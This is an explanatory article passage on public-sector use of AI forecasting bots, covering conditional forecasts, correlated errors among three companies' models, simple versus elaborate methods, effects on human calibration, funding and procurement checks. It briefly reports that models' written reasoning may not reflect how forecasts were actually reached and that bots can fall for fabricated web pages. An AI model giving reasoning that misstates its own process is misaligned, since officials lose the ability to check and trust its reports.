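Officials also need answers to questions that rarely appear in forecasting contests. A typical contest question is how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, while a mayor might ask how many lives an evacuation would save. The mayor's question is conditional because it depends on what the mayor does. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year before Alexander wrote, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he consulted thought AI had improved since then but was still behind top superforecasters.

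Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead an official. Cities that order evacuations may suffer more deaths than cities that don't, because they face worse storms. A bot could correctly forecast more deaths in cities that evacuate, even though evacuation saves lives. Researchers at the institute use a computer strategy game to test whether AI can distinguish causation from correlation, because they can replay the game from the same point with one decision changed.

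A published forecast can also change the event it predicts. Suppose an outbreak has an 80% chance of spreading if officials do nothing and a 20% chance if they act, and they act only when the published forecast is above 50%. Publishing 80% leads officials to act, which lowers the true chance to 20%, while publishing 20% leaves it at 80%, so no single number can be right. Publishing 50% gives the best expected Brier score, 0.25, but officials then do nothing and the chance of spread stays at 80%. The forecaster should instead publish both probabilities, one for each decision.

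### When several models make the same mistake

A government could ask several companies' models and average their answers. Averaging works because errors in opposite directions cancel out, so it helps less if the models tend to be wrong together. Suppose n equally good forecasters have no overall bias, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average then keeps this share of a single forecaster's error variance (its average squared error):

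(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

| Forecasters | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 47% | 87% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 82% |
| 100 | 1% | 21% | 80% |

Averaging ten forecasts with independent errors removes 90% of the error variance, but averaging ten whose errors correlate at 0.8 removes only 18%. Adding another 90 of these correlated forecasts raises the reduction to only about 20%.

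Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured how strongly the errors of three companies' models correlate on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Spiro gave each model the question and its background, without a web search, and calculated the error as the model's probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). The correlation was 0.82 between OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. All three models also overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts can't remove a bias they share.

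The models may have seen some of the answers in training, because the questions dated back as far as 2019. When Spiro removed 154 questions on which all three models had been nearly certain and correct, the average correlation rose only from 0.77 to 0.78.

Spiro concludes that the three models act as "a single oracle with noise" and contrasts them with people, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the human figures come from other research on different questions, and the method counts bad luck as shared error. If two people forecast the same coin tosses and each missed the correct 50% by about 10 points in unrelated ways, their errors would correlate at 0.96 by Spiro's measure, because the same tosses would surprise both of them.

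However, luck can't explain the whole result. The Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions, while the models scored 0.16 to 0.18. Even if all the crowd's error was bad luck, a rough calculation from Spiro's figures gives a correlation of about 0.5 between the models' remaining errors. Averaging ten such models would leave 55% of that error.

Spiro tested older models that could not search the web. Newer ones may share fewer mistakes because they can look up facts, or more because they read the same news. The Metaculus contests suggest that using more bots doesn't by itself help much. In early 2026, the top bot scored −4.5 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, far worse than the top ten, partly because many of the others were less skilled.

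*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), reports that adding a weaker forecaster that makes different errors can improve a group more than adding a stronger one that repeats the group's mistakes. Discussion between different models improved accuracy, but discussion between copies of the same model didn't. Giving each model different evidence also kept the models from following one another.

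Shared errors matter most when public bodies believe they have independent advice. Suppose three agencies each consult a different model, and each model misses one crisis in five. All three models will miss a given crisis less than 1% of the time if their errors are unrelated, but 20% of the time if they always miss the same crises. In the second case, each agency may also take the others' agreement as confirmation.

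Spiro also looked for signs that these errors had spread to people, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts later moved towards the models' answers, but the crowd's general movement towards the truth could explain this shift (p = 0.36). The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. It also used the first crowd forecast after 1 February 2023, when few people could have been using a chatbot for long. By 2026, one of the builders whom Dhawka and colleagues interviewed thought AI forecasts had influenced the crowd so much that it was no longer a reliable check on his bot.

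### When more reasoning helps

*When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (Wang, 2026) compared simple and elaborate methods on ForecastBench questions. The simplest method took a statistic, such as an economic indicator, and counted how often it had risen over past periods of the same length. The most elaborate combined five simulated specialists under a supervisor. Over 16 sets of questions, the simple method had an average Brier score of 0.184 and the elaborate one 0.205 (lower is better). Always answering 50% would score 0.25.

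The best method depended on the type of question. In one question set, the simple method did better on armed conflict data (0.111 against 0.154), while the elaborate method did slightly better on questions from the betting site Polymarket (0.017 against 0.021). Wang also tested a system that chose a method based on the available evidence, but across the 16 sets it scored almost the same as the simple method.

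This is a good reason to try a simple method first, but it is weak evidence that reasoning itself does harm, because no language model did the reasoning in these tests. Wang's specialists followed fixed rules that imitated AI agents.

Xu and colleagues describe more direct evidence from prediction markets, where models that reasoned at length were worse calibrated than others. The extra reasoning apparently made them more confident without adding evidence, and training that rewards only correct answers does not discourage this. Reasoning is more useful when it leads a bot to new information, such as a policy announcement that has not yet affected the statistics.

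A bot's written reasoning may also be a poor account of how it reached its forecast. Xu and colleagues cite research on models' inner activity which found that many forecasts were largely settled before the model began to write its reasoning. Officials can still check the facts in an explanation, but the forecast might not change if one of those facts proved wrong.

### What people learn from an AI's confidence

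Forecasts can also affect people's confidence when they later make judgments alone. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells were cancerous. They practised first with the correct answers and then with an AI's predictions, before taking a test without help.

The AI was a 94% accurate image classifier, not a language model. One group saw its original probabilities, which were underconfident given its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were well calibrated and often close to certain. The third saw only its classification of each cell.

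Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, which means the typical gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from about 25 percentage points to about 20. All three groups became slightly better at classifying cells, with no clear difference between them.

This is probably because the participants were right only about 70% of the time. If an AI that is right 94% of the time reports 75% confidence, it understates its accuracy but sets a suitable example for a novice. Reporting 94% would be accurate but may encourage a novice to be too certain.

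The experiment suggests that agencies should teach staff how their own accuracy compares with the AI's. Working with an accurate AI may not make staff better calibrated when the AI is unavailable. The experiment measured what people learned, not the quality of the decisions they made with the AI's help, so it does not show that public forecasters should understate their confidence.

### Who would pay for public forecasts

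An accurate forecast is often worth more to its owner if nobody else has it. Suppose a contract on a prediction market pays $1 if an event happens and costs 50 cents. A trader who knows the chance is 60% can expect to make 10 cents on each contract, or $1,000 on 10,000 of them. If she publishes her forecast first, other people will buy until the price reaches about 60 cents, and her profit will disappear. If she explained her method, she would lose future profits too.

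Markets give traders a strong reason to be accurate, but public users also need reasoning they can check, a track record that includes failures, and answers to questions that nobody will pay for. For example, a betting company can earn more from bets on a football match than from bets on whether a poor district's flood defences will fail.

Contests fill part of this gap, but they pay little for careful testing. One builder's bot cost about $1 a question, or about $100 for a 100-question test, and another's cost about €3 a question. These builders could expect to win a few thousand dollars at most. One of the best performers said he would need "way more money" to test more. Builders have to divide a small budget between safety and performance, as AI companies do.

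AI developers also subsidise the contests. Metaculus covers some of the entrants' costs with donations from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (Metaculus, 2026). A public service that relied on such donations would struggle if the donors withdrew.

The best argument for public AI forecasting is its low cost. Alexander writes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. At €3 a question, an agency could get AI answers to 1,000 questions for €3,000. De Neufville says AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. To answer one question, Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

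A bot can also be more explicit than an expert about how likely an event is. Philip Tetlock, who identified the first superforecasters, told a conference that experts use phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80%. He said prominent experts have little to gain from giving a number because "the best they can do is tie" (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). A bot has no career to protect, although the company that sells it may still want to hide a bad record.

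The low price covers only the model's answer. Someone still has to write a useful question, check the sources and later determine what happened. One bot produced 10 megabytes of records for each prediction, too much for anyone to read across 1,000 questions. An agency could reduce the work by checking a random sample of forecasts, plus every forecast that might change a decision.

A more serious concern is that officials might not use the forecasts at all. Alexander says it is hard to persuade politicians to take forecasts seriously. De Neufville thinks part of the problem is that people can't work out what to do from a single probability. They also need to know why an event is likely and what would make it less likely.

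Ezra Karger, who leads ForecastBench, suggested at the same conference as Tetlock that researchers should start with the questions policymakers care about. AI makes this more practical because an official can easily ask about many possible decisions. But AI has a weaker record on conditional questions like these, so the approach is promising but unproven. A trial could test it by giving forecasts to some officials but not others and comparing their decisions.

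Some organisations already publish AI forecasts in a form that outsiders can check. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists AI probabilities alongside those of experts and the Metaculus crowd. It includes the reasoning three companies supplied and records which questions have since been resolved. This is close to what public users need, though it doesn't show that any official has acted on the forecasts.

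### Checks a public body could demand

A public body has the most power to set conditions before it signs a contract. It could require the following checks, each of which addresses a known failure.

| Check | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| The supplier records every forecast before the outcome, and independent testers score them all. | Tests on old questions can leak the answers. |
| The testers compare the forecasts with market prices and simple historical frequencies. | No ForecastBench forecaster clearly beat the market price, and a simple method beat an elaborate one. |
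| The testers report results for rare and distant events separately, with the number of cases. | A good average over 99 questions reveals little about disasters. |
| All suppliers answer the same questions, and the testers measure how often they make the same mistakes. | Three companies' models had highly correlated errors. |
| The supplier links each important fact to its source, and a person checks the facts behind major decisions. | A bot misread a foreign website, and other bots can fall for fabricated web pages. |
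| The supplier gives separate forecasts for acting and not acting. | A warning can prevent the event it predicts. |
| The supplier announces changes to its system and repeats a fixed set of tests after each one. | A builder's bug made his bot's forecasts worse without any obvious sign. |

Independent scoring should come first, because hospitals that bought the first Epic sepsis model had to rely on its maker's figures. Most of the other checks need only good records and some staff time. Shared mistakes are harder to deal with, because a body can't fix them by buying a similar model from another company. It would need a forecaster that works differently, such as a statistical model or a group of people who answer before seeing the AI's forecast.
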